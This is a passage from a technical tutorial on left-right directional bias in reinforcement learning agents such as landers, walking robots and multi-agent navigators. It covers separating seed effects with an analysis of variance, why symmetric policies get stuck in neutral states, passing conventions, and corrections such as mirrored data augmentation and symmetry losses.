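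Katayama and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the combination of the robot's hardware design and their reward settings. They added mirrored training data to correct it but did not publish a comparison with and without that data, so the size of its effect is unknown. The robot's small, weak motors might also contribute, since the robot has fewer ways to correct an uneven step when a motor is near its limit, but the researchers did not make this link.

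A task can have the same effect. In *Morphological Symmetry-aware Generalized Policy Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hakoda, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robot hands to swap two balls by throwing them to each other. Ordinary PPO earned reward quickly at first but ended up transferring only one ball. Their method, which builds the left-right symmetry into the policy, took about 40% longer to reach half of PPO's best return, but its best return was 47% higher. One throw is easier to learn than two at once, and an agent that has perfected a single throw may have to drop that ball many times before it learns to throw both.

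Hakoda and colleagues also argue that robots with many joints are especially prone to bias. These robots can make the same movement in many ways, which makes the estimated gradients noisier and lets accidental asymmetries accumulate. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

A symmetric body or task makes both one-sided solutions equally easy, so we should expect strong biases in most agents, with the direction varying between seeds. To test the body's influence, a researcher could move the humanoid's feet further apart in the simulator and train new agents. If their biases varied much less than before, the narrow stance was at least partly responsible for the original variation.

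### What DQN and PPO networks represent

The choice of algorithm also affects how a network represents symmetric states. Halvagal and colleagues studied this in the comparison of DQN and PPO described at the start. Their maze required six two-way choices to reach the goal. The two networks received the same overhead pictures of the maze and had identical layers up to the outputs.

After training, the researchers recorded each network's internal activity for every position in the maze and subtracted the average activity. They then compared the activity for pairs of positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activity patterns point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. As reported earlier, DQN grouped symmetric positions by this measure, while PPO grouped positions with the same best action.

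The two groupings overlap, which could have produced a misleading result. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent under the symmetries and 30% shared a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so DQN was bound to show some similarity between same-action positions. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were equivalent, so the overlap can't explain the PPO result.

DQN also reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, while PPO uses fresh experience from its current one. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which learns action values like DQN but from fresh experience like PPO. In a smaller maze, its network grouped equivalent positions the way DQN's did. Whether an algorithm learns values or learns a policy directly therefore seems to matter more than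 the source of its data.

The results were less clear-cut in other tasks. In cart-pole, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Both networks had similar activity for states with the same action and opposite activity for states with different actions, but only DQN's activity was more similar for mirrored pairs than for random ones. In the video game Pong, which has a symmetry between top and bottom, DQN's activity was slightly more similar for mirrored pairs, but PPO's was not. PPO grouped states by action only near the end of the network.

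None of this shows that DQN's behaviour is more symmetric. Mirrored states often require opposite actions, so a network with exactly the same activity in both would take the same action, which is usually wrong. In the tanh network without bias terms, activity in mirrored states is exactly opposite (a cosine similarity of −1), yet the policy is perfectly equivariant. High similarity between mirrored states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equivariance. Halvagal and colleagues leave testing the representations for equivariance to future work, and they did not measure side preferences or competence gaps.

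Differences did appear when agents moved between games. On Breakout, which has left-right symmetry like Space Invaders, DQN agents that first learned Space Invaders scored 5.45, compared with 4.15 for agents without that training. PPO agents scored 5.06 with the training and 5.13 without it. On Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry instead, training on Space Invaders first lowered DQN's score from 11.78 to 5.89. These results only hint that DQN makes better use of symmetry, because each condition had three seeds and the algorithms differ in many other ways. Future experiments could test whether DQN also transfers more skill from one side of a task to the other, which would narrow a competence gap.

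### Separating initial weights from experience

Most programs use one seed for everything, so changing it changes both the initial weights and the experience. Hakoda and colleagues, for example, found that most of the methods they compared gave considerably different results across five seeds, and attributed the variation to the weights and the experience together.

Separating the two requires two seeds. The program uses the first to create the network and the second for everything afterwards, including the terrain, pushes, choice of actions and order of the training data. A tester can then combine every set of weights with every sampling seed. Suppose four of each produce 16 landers, with these percentages of left landings in 1,000 test landings per lander:

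| Initial weights | Sampling seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 68 | 63 | 71 | 62 | 66 |
| B | 41 | 35 | 44 | 32 | 38 |
| C | 57 | 49 | 52 | 58 | 54 |
| D | 46 | 37 | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 53 | 46 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

An analysis of variance splits the variation among the landers into a part from the rows, a part from the columns and a remainder. The row averages differ from 50 by 16, −12, 4 and −8. Their squares add up to 480, and multiplying by the four landers in each row gives 1,920. The columns give 4 × (9 + 16 + 9 + 4) = 152. The total for all 16 landers is 2,172, which leaves 100 that neither the rows nor the columns explain.

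Dividing by the degrees of freedom (3, 3 and 9) gives mean squares of 640, 50.7 and 11.1. The row and column averages also contain some of the unexplained variation, so the tester subtracts it before estimating each variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{weights}} = \frac{640 - 11.1}{4} = 157, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{50.7 - 11.1}{4} = 10.$$

Adding the remaining 11 gives a total of 178, of which the initial weights account for 88% and the sampling seeds and the remainder for about 6% each. In this example, a lander's initial weights largely determine which side it favours.

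If the sampling seeds had the largest share instead, the same early pushes or terrain would be tilting different networks the same way, and the first few hundred episodes would be worth examining. A large remainder would mean that the outcome depends on the particular combination of weights and experience. This is likely when early luck matters, because two different networks soon act differently and collect different experience even with the same sampling seed. The remainder also includes chance in the test landings, which contributes about 2.5 here. If all 16 landers leaned left by similar amounts, the tester should suspect the simulator, the curriculum or the code.

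Results from four sets of initial weights show that the initial weights matter here, but four sets are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The estimated standard deviation across sets is 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7 to 47. Adding new sets of initial weights would improve this estimate more than adding new sampling seeds.

### Training in a mirrored world

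A tester can also separate causes in the agent from causes in the world by leaving the mirrored wrapper on throughout training and testing, so that the agent's left is always the world's right. Training this way from weights A is equivalent to training from the mirror image of A in the ordinary environment.

The landers from weights A came down on the left 66% of the time on average. Suppose the tester trains four more from the same weights through the wrapper and records where they land in the real, unreflected world:

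| Left landings after mirrored training | Likely source |
| --- | --- |
| About 34% | The agent: its initial weights, or a rule such as taking the first action in a tie |
| About 66% | The world: the simulator, or a curriculum that starts on one side |
| Sometimes well above 50%, sometimes well below | Chance in the experience each run collects |

An average of 44% would suggest that both the agent and the world contribute. The deviations from 50% would be +16 and −6 points, so by the same arithmetic as before, the agent contributes about 11 points and the world about 5. A single mirrored run could be misleading because mirroring also changes the experience the agent collects.

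The same comparison works for a bias shared by agents trained with the same recipe, provided each run starts from new random weights. The effects of those weights average out over many agents, so if the shared bias reverses under mirrored training, the likely cause is a fixed rule in the agent's code.

### Following the bias through training

The tester can find when a bias began by calculating the signed measure for each checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, starting with the untrained network. Each calculation uses the same set of states and their mirror images. An untrained lander nearly always crashes, so the earlier method of recording its side before touchdown is useful here too.

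A lean that is present before training and never changes direction suggests that the initial weights are the cause. A lean that grows only after the agent has collected more experience on one side suggests early exploration, and a sudden change at the start of a new training stage suggests the curriculum. With a body like the small humanoid's, the lean would probably appear when the robot first managed to walk.

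Wang and colleagues tracked their robot's preference in this way, testing each checkpoint from 200 random starting positions. They recorded how often the robot went to the nearest target, how often the nearest target was in each place on the list, and how often the robot went to the target in each place. The second record was a control. If the nearest target is equally often first, second and third on the list but the robot nearly always chooses the second target, the starting positions can't explain the preference.

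When a lean appears doesn't prove what caused it, but a tester can investigate by restarting training from a saved copy. Suppose a lander has no clear lean after 100,000 steps and a strong left lean after 300,000. The tester restarts training from the 100,000-step copy ten times, each with a new sampling seed. If about half of the new landers lean right, later experience determined the direction. If all ten lean left, something had already determined it by step 100,000, even though the signed measure did not yet show it.

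## When an asymmetric policy is acceptable or necessary

Some biases don't hurt performance, and in a few situations an agent must break the symmetry to do its task. The clearest example is a neutral state, such as the middle square of the corridor, where nothing distinguishes left from right.

### Why a symmetric policy gets stuck

A neutral state is its own mirror image, so the condition for a deterministic equivariant policy, $\pi(\bar s) = \overline{\pi(s)}$, becomes

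$$\pi(s) = \overline{\pi(s)}.$$

The policy can therefore choose only an action that is its own mirror image. With discrete actions, the lander can fire the main engine or do nothing, and with continuous throttles it must keep the side throttle at zero. In the corridor, no action is its own mirror image, so no deterministic policy is equivariant.

If nothing in the environment is random, the agent also never leaves the neutral states. Suppose action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. By symmetry, $\bar a$ leads from $\bar s$ to $\bar s'$. Since $\bar s = s$ and $\bar a = a$, these are the same step, so $s' = \bar s'$. The next state is neutral, and so is every state after it.

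Abreu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that starts an episode standing in a symmetric pose. If a symmetric policy raises the left foot in this state, it must raise the right foot in the mirrored state, which is the same state, so the robot can't raise just one foot. It can jump with both legs, but it then lands in another symmetric state. In *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of making simulated walkers symmetric and found that a character occasionally settled on a hopping gait. Mittal and colleagues point out that a four-legged robot has the same problem, and that if its front and back are also interchangeable, it can't lift one foot without lifting all four.

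An agent with a symmetric policy can't steer to either side of an obstacle it faces head-on, so it has to stop or hit the obstacle. Xie and Smidt (2024) describe the general problem in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, where they explain that the output of an equivariant function is always at least as symmetric as its input. In one example, a network has to find the lowest point of the energy curve $(x^2-1)^2$, which has two equally low points, at −1 and 1. An equivariant network can't return either one, so it returns their average, 0, which is the highest point between them.

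States close to a neutral one are also affected, because a neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input. Suppose a robot steers away from the centre line at a speed, in metres per second, equal to its distance from the line in metres. From an initial offset $x_0$, its offset after $t$ seconds is $x_0 e^t$. To clear an obstacle, it must be 1 metre off the line. This takes 2.3 seconds from an offset of 10 centimetres, 4.6 seconds from 1 centimetre and 6.9 seconds from 1 millimetre. If the robot reaches the obstacle after 5 seconds, it will collide if its initial offset was below about 7 millimetres. A policy that picks from a list of actions can avoid this slow zone by switching abruptly from left to right.

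### Breaking the tie with chance, memory or a nudge

A policy that chooses at random can be equivariant and still leave a neutral state, as long as left and right have equal probabilities. In the corridor, one coin toss is enough, because the first step takes the agent off the middle square. In front of a wide obstacle, a new toss at every step works less well. A robot that moves 1 centimetre sideways per step will typically be only about 10 centimetres off the line after 100 steps, compared with 1 metre if it keeps to its first choice.

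It is better to make the random choice once and remember it. Xie and Smidt propose a similar method for networks that model physical systems, using a randomly drawn extra input to break the tie. For an agent, this input could be a number $c$, either 1 or −1, that stays fixed for the whole episode and changes sign under the mirror map. The mirror image of $(s, c)$ is then $(\bar s, -c)$, which always differs from $(s, c)$, so no state is neutral any more. A deterministic policy can go left when $c = 1$ and right when $c = -1$ and still be equivariant.

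Memory helps only if it preserves an earlier asymmetry, such as which foot last touched the ground. *SWAP* (2026), an equivariant controller for robot parkour, has both randomness and memory, since it samples its actions and receives a history of the robot's sensor readings. A clock can also break the tie between left and right. In one method that Abdolhosseini and colleagues tested, the walker uses its policy for the first half of each gait cycle and the mirror image of that policy for the second half. The method treats an even stance at the start of a cycle as the mirror image of an even stance halfway through, so the clock determines which foot moves.

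A small disturbance is often the simplest solution. Abdolhosseini and colleagues added random noise to each joint in the starting pose, which worked in most cases. The lander doesn't need added noise, because its random initial push and engine jitter almost always move it off the centre line.

### Symmetric policies that move unevenly

An equivariant policy can move unevenly when galloping as well as when climbing a box. In a gallop, one front foot always lands ahead of the other. Mirroring a gallop that leads with the left foot gives one that leads with the right, and an equivariant policy can produce either, depending on how the animal or robot starts. Abdolhosseini and colleagues also note that a walker may learn to always keep one foot in front, perhaps because this helps its balance.

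Their measurements show that a symmetric policy can still produce asymmetric motion. For a three-dimensional walker, the average effort of the two legs differed by 10.6% with a network that was equivariant by construction and by 6.4% with an ordinary network. A second measure, which compares joint movements, gave the opposite ranking, with 0.58 for the equivariant network and 2.16 for the ordinary one (lower is more even). The researchers warn that the effort measure can mislead because it may treat a strong push at one hip as equivalent to a strong push at the opposite knee.

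Uneven motion is still a useful clue to left-right bias. In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), a four-legged robot had to turn left and right while standing on two legs. The ordinary policy had an uneven gait, and its left and right turns did not match. To tell a harmless gallop from a side preference, a tester can start the robot from a pose and then from that pose's mirror image. The policy is treating the two starts alike if the leading foot changes sides, and has a side preference if the same foot leads both times.

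### Two agents in each other's way

Two agents that meet head-on can get stuck in the same way as one agent in front of an obstacle. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied robots that follow a fixed formula rather than a learned policy. Each robot moves towards its goal, with a correction that pushes it directly away from any robot that is too close. If the two robots and their goals all lie on one line, the movement and the correction both point along it, so neither robot ever moves sideways. Grover, Liu and Sycara proved that the robots then always stop short of their goals, even if one heads for its goal more aggressively, a difference that leaves the scene symmetric across the line. A small disturbance can free them, though they may get stuck again.

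A difference between the robots helps when their paths cross at an angle. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a controller that detects a nearly symmetric conflict between two robots and changes their speeds so that one gets through before the other arrives.

Learning agents can find a similar solution on their own. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, used DQN to train two agents on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one. It received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step. The agents saw the grid as an image showing both positions and the target edge. In one version they started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles.

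The agents started from symmetric positions but learned different behaviour. One went straight to its target. The other stepped aside when they met head-on and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed. Whichever agent found the reward first, by chance, settled into the direct route, and the other learned to give way.

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this with the Hawk-Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology in which two animals compete for a resource and each can either fight or give way. Let $r_s$ be the return for going straight without a collision, $r_a$ the return for avoiding the other agent, and $r_d$ the return for a collision, with $r_s > r_a > r_d$. One agent's return then depends on both choices:

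| | Other agent goes straight | Other agent avoids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This agent goes straight | $r_d$ | $r_s$ |
| This agent avoids | $r_a$ | $r_a$ |

An agent does best to avoid the other agent if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other avoids it. One agent going straight while the other avoids it is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

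The game also has an even-handed equilibrium, in which both agents go straight with the same probability $p$. Each must then be indifferent between its two options, so

$$p\,r_d + (1-p)\,r_s = r_a, \qquad p = \frac{r_s - r_a}{r_s - r_d}.$$

With returns of 10, 8 and −50, for example, $p$ is 1 in 30, and both agents get 8 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. Under the asymmetric arrangement, the agent that gives way still gets 8, and the other gets 10.

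This comparison assumes that avoiding reduces an agent's reward by the same amount whatever the other agent does. If both agents gave way and each had to step only half as far aside, each might get 9. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected an equal split of this kind. The payoffs they give come from the design of the rewards, and they report neither measured returns nor the number of training runs, so it is unclear how reliably training produces the asymmetric arrangement.

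### Conventions such as passing on the right

When two agents meet head-on, each can step aside half as far as one would have to alone, but they must agree on a direction. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and collide if one moves right and the other left. The rule "always pass on the right" solves this problem. It breaks the symmetry between left and right but preserves the symmetry between the agents, since both follow the same rule.

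Philosophers call such a rule a convention, an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that lets a group coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. An equivariant policy can't follow either rule, because in a head-on meeting it must choose left and right equally often. Two agents that use such a policy and choose independently pick compatible directions only half the time.

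Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw a passing convention emerge without any rule or reward for it. Two simulated agents that had to swap places passed each other on the right, and kept doing so when the researchers shifted their starting positions slightly. With a larger shift, the agents took the shorter way round, even if that meant passing on the left. Agents that differed in size and speed also tended to pass on the left, so the convention was not consistent. It depended largely on the network's initial weights and the random training cases.

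Chen and colleagues chose the convention themselves by adding a small penalty for situations in which another agent approached on the wrong side. They could then train either a right-handed or a left-handed policy from the same initial network. The right-handed policy passed correctly in every test case within 700 training episodes. When they made the penalised region 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes. The penalty deliberately makes the environment asymmetric, so a mirror test of its rewards should fail.

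### When agents with different conventions meet

A convention works only among agents that share it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right, with the side settled at random in each training run. Each robot avoids its own training partner, but robots from different runs crash half the time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) calls this "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking".

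An agent may need an asymmetric policy when the agents around it already follow a left-right convention. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a traffic game in which ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision. In some of the 20 training runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. An agent did well among its training partners but worse among nine agents with the opposite convention. It learned the convention of the group it would join when it was also rewarded during training for matching 20 of that group's observed actions. Imitating the 20 actions without reinforcement learning was not enough.

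Conventions turn the earlier comparison of training recipes upside down. If a fraction $q$ of a recipe's agents pass on the right and the rest on the left, two agents from different runs are compatible with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

The chance that two randomly chosen agents pass on the same side is 50% if the population is evenly split and 82% if nine in ten pass on the right. A training recipe whose agents all prefer the same side is therefore better for agents that have to pass each other. To find out which agents are compatible, a tester can pair every agent with every other and record the joint return, as *ConventionPlay* (2026) does. Agents that share a convention score well together and badly with the rest.

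Agents that can't agree in advance can sometimes use an option that has no mirror image. In a game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Strangers who pick at random from the nine better levers match one time in nine and get 0.11 on average, so they should both choose the tenth. When two robots meet head-on, slowing down might be the equivalent of the tenth lever, because it delays them but doesn't require them to agree on a side.

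Separately trained agents are not always incompatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five training runs did almost as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. This may be because the real road layouts already determined which side to use.

In other tasks the problem persists, but having language models write the policies as code can now avoid it. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reports results from a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 172 with their own partners but only 36 with agents from other runs. The researchers then asked language models to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, yet programs that GPT-6 Astra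 wrote in separate sessions scored 191 together, compared with 198 with their own copies. Programs from different companies' models were also compatible.

### Judging a measured bias

Whether a bias needs correcting depends on how much harm it does and to whom. A lower bound on the lost return is easy to compute. The earlier lander, which scores 290 from the left and 150 from the right, could score 290 from both sides by mirroring its better approach, so its bias lowers its average return by at least 70 points.

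The loss on the weaker side alone is 140 points, which matters more to anyone who depends on that side. If only 5% of approaches came from the right, the average loss would shrink to 7 points, but each of those approaches would be as bad as before.

Equal returns on both sides don't prove that a preference is harmless, because the agent may be avoiding something it does badly. A tester can check by forcing the agent to take the other option and letting it continue from there. If the return falls, the agent is less competent at handling that option.

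A bias can also begin to hurt performance under disturbance. An agent that always passes an obstacle on the left needs another way past when the left is blocked. When Mittal and colleagues tried their box-climbing policy on a physical robot, its fast turns often disrupted the robot's perception of its surroundings and made the robot misstep. Repeating the mirrored pairs with stronger pushes, wind or sensor noise can show whether the gap between the sides widens.

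Finally, a bias can be an advantage when other people or agents need to predict the agent's choice or make the same one. For example, a robot that always steps to its right is easier to walk past than one that picks a side at random. But the bias has to match the local convention, because a robot that consistently passes on the wrong side is worse than an unbiased one.

By these standards, it is harmless for a lander to always fire its left engine when the two side engines are equally good. The lander loses no return, has no weaker side, and shares the landing area with no other agent. The tester only needs to confirm that it lands equally well after being forced to fire the right engine and when pushed harder. The habit may even be useful. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophical note, argues that a single individual can also have conventions, which coordinate its past and future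 selves. If an agent has no memory, always breaking ties to the left keeps it from undoing at one step what it began at the previous step.

The lander that Bewley and Lawry studied is different, because it lost return when it approached from the right and missed the pad. Wind could make such misses more frequent, and the landing spot would matter to anyone waiting at the pad. This bias is worth correcting even though the lander's average score is high.

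## Removing the bias and testing again

The quickest repair for a lander like Bewley and Lawry's is to use the mirrored wrapper and leave the network unchanged. If the craft flies well from the left and badly from the right, the wrapper can turn every approach from the right into one from the left. At the start of each episode, the program checks which side the initial push sends the craft to. If it is the weaker side, the program turns the wrapper on for the whole episode. In a symmetric environment, the earlier lander that scored 290 from the left and 150 from the right would then score 290 from both.

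Abreu and colleagues call this kind of method relabelling. In their example, a robot that throws a ball has a "throwing arm" and a "stabilizing arm" instead of a left and a right arm, and the user swaps the labels depending on the side of the next throw.

The choice of side must stay fixed during the episode. If it followed the craft's current position, the steering could reverse every time the craft crossed the centre line. The method also requires the agent to be better on the same side throughout. If the agent brakes better on the left but recovers from a tilt better on the right, neither setting of the wrapper gives it both skills.

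### Averaging a policy with its mirror image

Averaging seems simpler because nobody has to decide which side is better. For continuous actions, the averaged policy is

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(s) + \overline{\pi(\bar s)}\big],$$

which is exactly equivariant. It works well when the two actions nearly agree. If the policy sets a side throttle of 0.30 where its mirror image sets 0.34, then 0.32 is probably fine.

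Averaging an agent's action with the mirror image of its action in the mirrored position fails when the two are alternatives. Suppose a robot always passes a pillar on the left. When it is 2 centimetres to the right of the centre line, it steers at −0.8, which is hard left. At 2 centimetres to the left, it steers at −0.9, whose mirror image is +0.9. The average in the first position is (−0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.05, so the robot drives almost straight ahead and hits the pillar, although either manoeuvre alone would have been safe.

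Averaging probabilities avoids this blend but, as in a neutral state, it is better to choose at random once per episode, here by tossing a coin to decide whether the wrapper is on. This balances landings between left and right but doesn't make the agent more skilful. The uneven lander would average 220 from both sides, and half its flights would be as poor as its old approaches from the right. To improve the policy itself, we have to change its training.

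### Training on mirrored experience

Symmetry augmentation adds a reflected copy of each recorded step to the training data. If the lander fired its left engine in state $s$, then in the copy it fires its right engine in the mirrored state $\bar s$, receives the same reward, and moves to the mirrored next state.

For some algorithms, adding reflected experience is enough. Bewley and Lawry's lander learned with Soft Actor-Critic, which stores past experience and learns the values of actions from it. In a symmetric environment, the reflection of a stored step could also have happened, so the program can add it to the store.

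PPO needs more care because it learns from actions that its current policy has just chosen. It weights each one by a ratio, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. For a reflected step, there are two candidates for this ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\bar a \mid \bar s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\bar a \mid \bar s)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\bar a \mid \bar s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

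Mittal and colleagues argue for the second. The mirror image of the old policy would have produced the reflected step, and it takes $\bar a$ in $\bar s$ with the same probability as the old policy took $a$ in $s$. For the same reason, the reflected action can keep the original action's estimated advantage.

The difference is large when the policy is lopsided. Suppose the old policy fired the left engine in $s$ with probability 0.5, but the right engine in $\bar s$ with probability only 0.01. If the action turned out well, PPO typically raises the probability of firing the right engine in $\bar s$ until the ratio reaches 1.2. With the first ratio, this happens at a probability of 0.012, so the update barely changes what the policy does in $\bar s$. With the second, the probability can rise to 0.6 before the ratio reaches 1.2.

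If the action turned out badly, PPO puts no upper limit on the ratio. If other updates raise the probability in $\bar s$ to 0.05, the first ratio would be 5, and the penalty would be correspondingly large. The second ratio would be 0.1, low enough that PPO would not penalize the action. With continuous actions, the old probability density can be far smaller still. Mittal and colleagues found that training on cart-pole was unstable with the first ratio but stable in all five runs with the second.

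Even the second ratio leaves out how often the policy and its mirror image visit each state. This matters little if the two start out alike, as they roughly do when the initial weights are small. On cart-pole, larger initial weights led to lower returns and a larger mirror discrepancy. Adding a small symmetry loss restored much of the symmetry but did not raise the returns to those of networks with small initial weights. Training a new lander with augmentation is therefore safer than continuing to train a biased one.

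### Four robot tasks with and without augmentation

In their main test, Mittal and colleagues compared the plain PPO results described earlier with augmented PPO on four simulated tasks, again with 500 runs per goal. The gap below is the largest difference in average return between equivalent goals.

| Task | Return, plain | Gap, plain | Return, augmented | Gap, augmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
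| Cart-pole | −2.507 | 0.353 | −1.928 | 0.003 |
| Four-legged robot climbing a box | 15.544 | 1.022 | 17.462 | 0.124 |
| Four-legged robot pushing a cube | 16.331 | 2.255 | 18.373 | 0.424 |
| Three-fingered hand turning a cube | 2153.343 | 75.752 | 2285.125 | 7.884 |

The gap shrank by 81% to 99%, and the return rose in every task. In every task except cube-pushing, the average return with augmentation is higher than plain PPO's average plus the whole gap, so it must exceed plain PPO's return even on its best goal. Augmentation therefore did more than raise the weak side to the level of the strong one, presumably because the agent also used what it learned on each side to improve on the other.

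The behaviour changed as well. The cart-pole policy handled both starting sides equally well, and the climbing robot climbed straight up, forwards or backwards, leading with any leg. The pushing robot used whichever legs were nearest the cube. Under plain PPO, the hand sometimes flipped the cube on the table before lifting it and sometimes lifted it directly, even for goals that differed only by a rotation. With augmentation, the hand used the same pattern for all such goals and finished sooner.

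Augmentation also helped when the climbing robot's curriculum introduced random starting angles. The augmented policy recovered almost immediately, because its reflected data already included boxes behind the robot.

The results have no margins of error, and the published training curves come from only three seeds per method. But the gap fell sharply in four different tasks, which would be very unlikely if augmentation had no effect.

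Mittal and colleagues then ran the climbing policy on a physical robot with an uneven payload and worn motors. The robot climbed boxes in front of and behind it in nearly the same way, without the fast turns that had caused missteps. They don't report the number of trials or the returns for each direction, so the test shows that the behaviour transfers to hardware but not how large a gap remains between the two directions.

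### A phone-powered humanoid and a salamander

Mirrored data also corrected a one-sided walk in a cheap humanoid robot. *PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot 48 centimetres tall that uses a smartphone as its computer and sensors. Without mirroring, the simulated robot kept its left foot in front and carried most of its weight on its right leg. The researchers attributed this gait to the robot's weak motors, which they said made it an easy local optimum.

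They mirrored each batch of experience for the policy, but trained the value network, which estimates future reward during learning, only on the original data. Some of the value network's inputs were in world coordinates, which they could not mirror without knowing the robot's heading. This approach is useful when the mirror map is reliable for the policy's inputs but not for everything else.

After training, they told each of five policies per method to walk forward for 20 seconds in a simulation without noise or disturbances:

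| Measure | Without mirroring | With mirroring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in joint angles between mirrored runs (radians) | 0.254 | 0.003 |
| Left-right difference in torque | 20.5% | 3.4% |
| Left-right difference in mechanical power | 33.9% | 4.0% |

The returns also varied less between seeds. The physical robot walked too, but Hou and colleagues did not measure its left-right balance.

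A study of a salamander-like robot did compare mirrored commands on the physical machine, and the results were more mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot*, trained it to follow 22 movement commands and used both left-right and front-back reflections. They ran each command three times for 25 seconds. Four left-right pairs show the range of results:

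| Pair of commands | Rewards without augmentation | Rewards with augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk left / right | 7.65 / 6.74 | 10.86 / 11.44 |
| Turn on the spot clockwise / anticlockwise | 7.10 / 12.19 | 24.10 / 23.34 |
| Curve forwards clockwise / anticlockwise | 5.94 / 9.93 | 9.92 / 13.58 |
| Curve backwards clockwise / anticlockwise | 14.32 / 10.14 | 9.25 / 11.74 |

The left-right gap for turning on the spot fell from 5.09 to 0.76. For forward curves it hardly changed, from 3.99 to 3.66, even though both rewards rose. For backward curves it shrank from 4.18 to 2.49, partly because the reward for the stronger direction dropped by more than a third. Liu and colleagues emphasise the higher averages and lower variances within groups of commands, which hide these exceptions. With three repetitions each, some remaining differences may be noise, and others may come from the robot itself.

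### Penalising the mirror discrepancy

A symmetry loss leaves the data alone and changes what training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \pi(\bar s_i) - \overline{\pi(s_i)} \big\rVert^2.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the discrepancy counts. A low weight may leave the bias in place, while a high one can interfere with learning the task. In tests by Mittal and colleagues, higher weights reduced the discrepancy but slowed learning. Some of their climbing policies trained this way never recovered when the curriculum introduced random starting angles.

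The penalty also doesn't depend on reward. It is as low for two equally bad landings as for two equally good ones, and if the agent discovers a better action on one side, the penalty can pull it back towards the old action on the other. With augmentation, the estimated advantages are higher for the better action on both sides. Abreu and colleagues add that the penalty depends on the units of the actions. Expressing a throttle as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies the squared difference by 10,000, so a weight that works for one robot may be useless for another.

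### Why two comparisons disagree

An earlier comparison gave symmetry loss the advantage. Abdolhosseini and colleagues trained simulated walkers with plain PPO and four corrections, running each combination five times. The fourth correction is the method of mirrored half-strides described earlier. Lower scores on their measure of joint movement mean a more even gait:

| Method | 2D walker | 3D walker | Stepping blocks | Cassie robot |
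| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 1.06 | 2.16 | could not walk | 0.49 |
| Symmetry augmentation | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Symmetry loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Mirrored half-strides | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Equivariant network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

No method was best in every case. Abdolhosseini and colleagues judged augmentation the least effective overall and symmetry loss the most consistent. But by their other measure, which compares the effort of the two legs, the Cassie robot was less even with symmetry loss (15.7% asymmetry) than with plain PPO (9.3%).

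Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. The 2019 study was about even-looking gaits for animation, while Mittal and colleagues compared performance on mirrored tasks, which is a more relevant test for directional bias. The 2019 results for return were mixed, since plain PPO ended with the highest return on the 3D walker but failed to make progress on the stepping blocks in all five runs.

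The probability ratio likely matters too. The 2019 researchers added reflected steps to PPO's ordinary batch, recognising that the policy might rarely choose such actions itself but not considering this a critical problem. Mittal and colleagues blame these improbable actions for the weak results of augmentation in earlier work. Their cart-pole test supports this explanation, but separating the ratio's effect from that of the different tasks would require rerunning the 2019 walkers with the second ratio.

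The 2019 researchers used a weight of 4 for the symmetry loss in every task and found that the exact value mattered little, but the later study found that it depended on the task, so it is worth trying several weights on a new problem.

### Building the symmetry into the network

An equivariant network cannot learn a directional bias, whatever its weights. For the lander, two ordinary networks, $f$ and $h$, are enough to score the engines:

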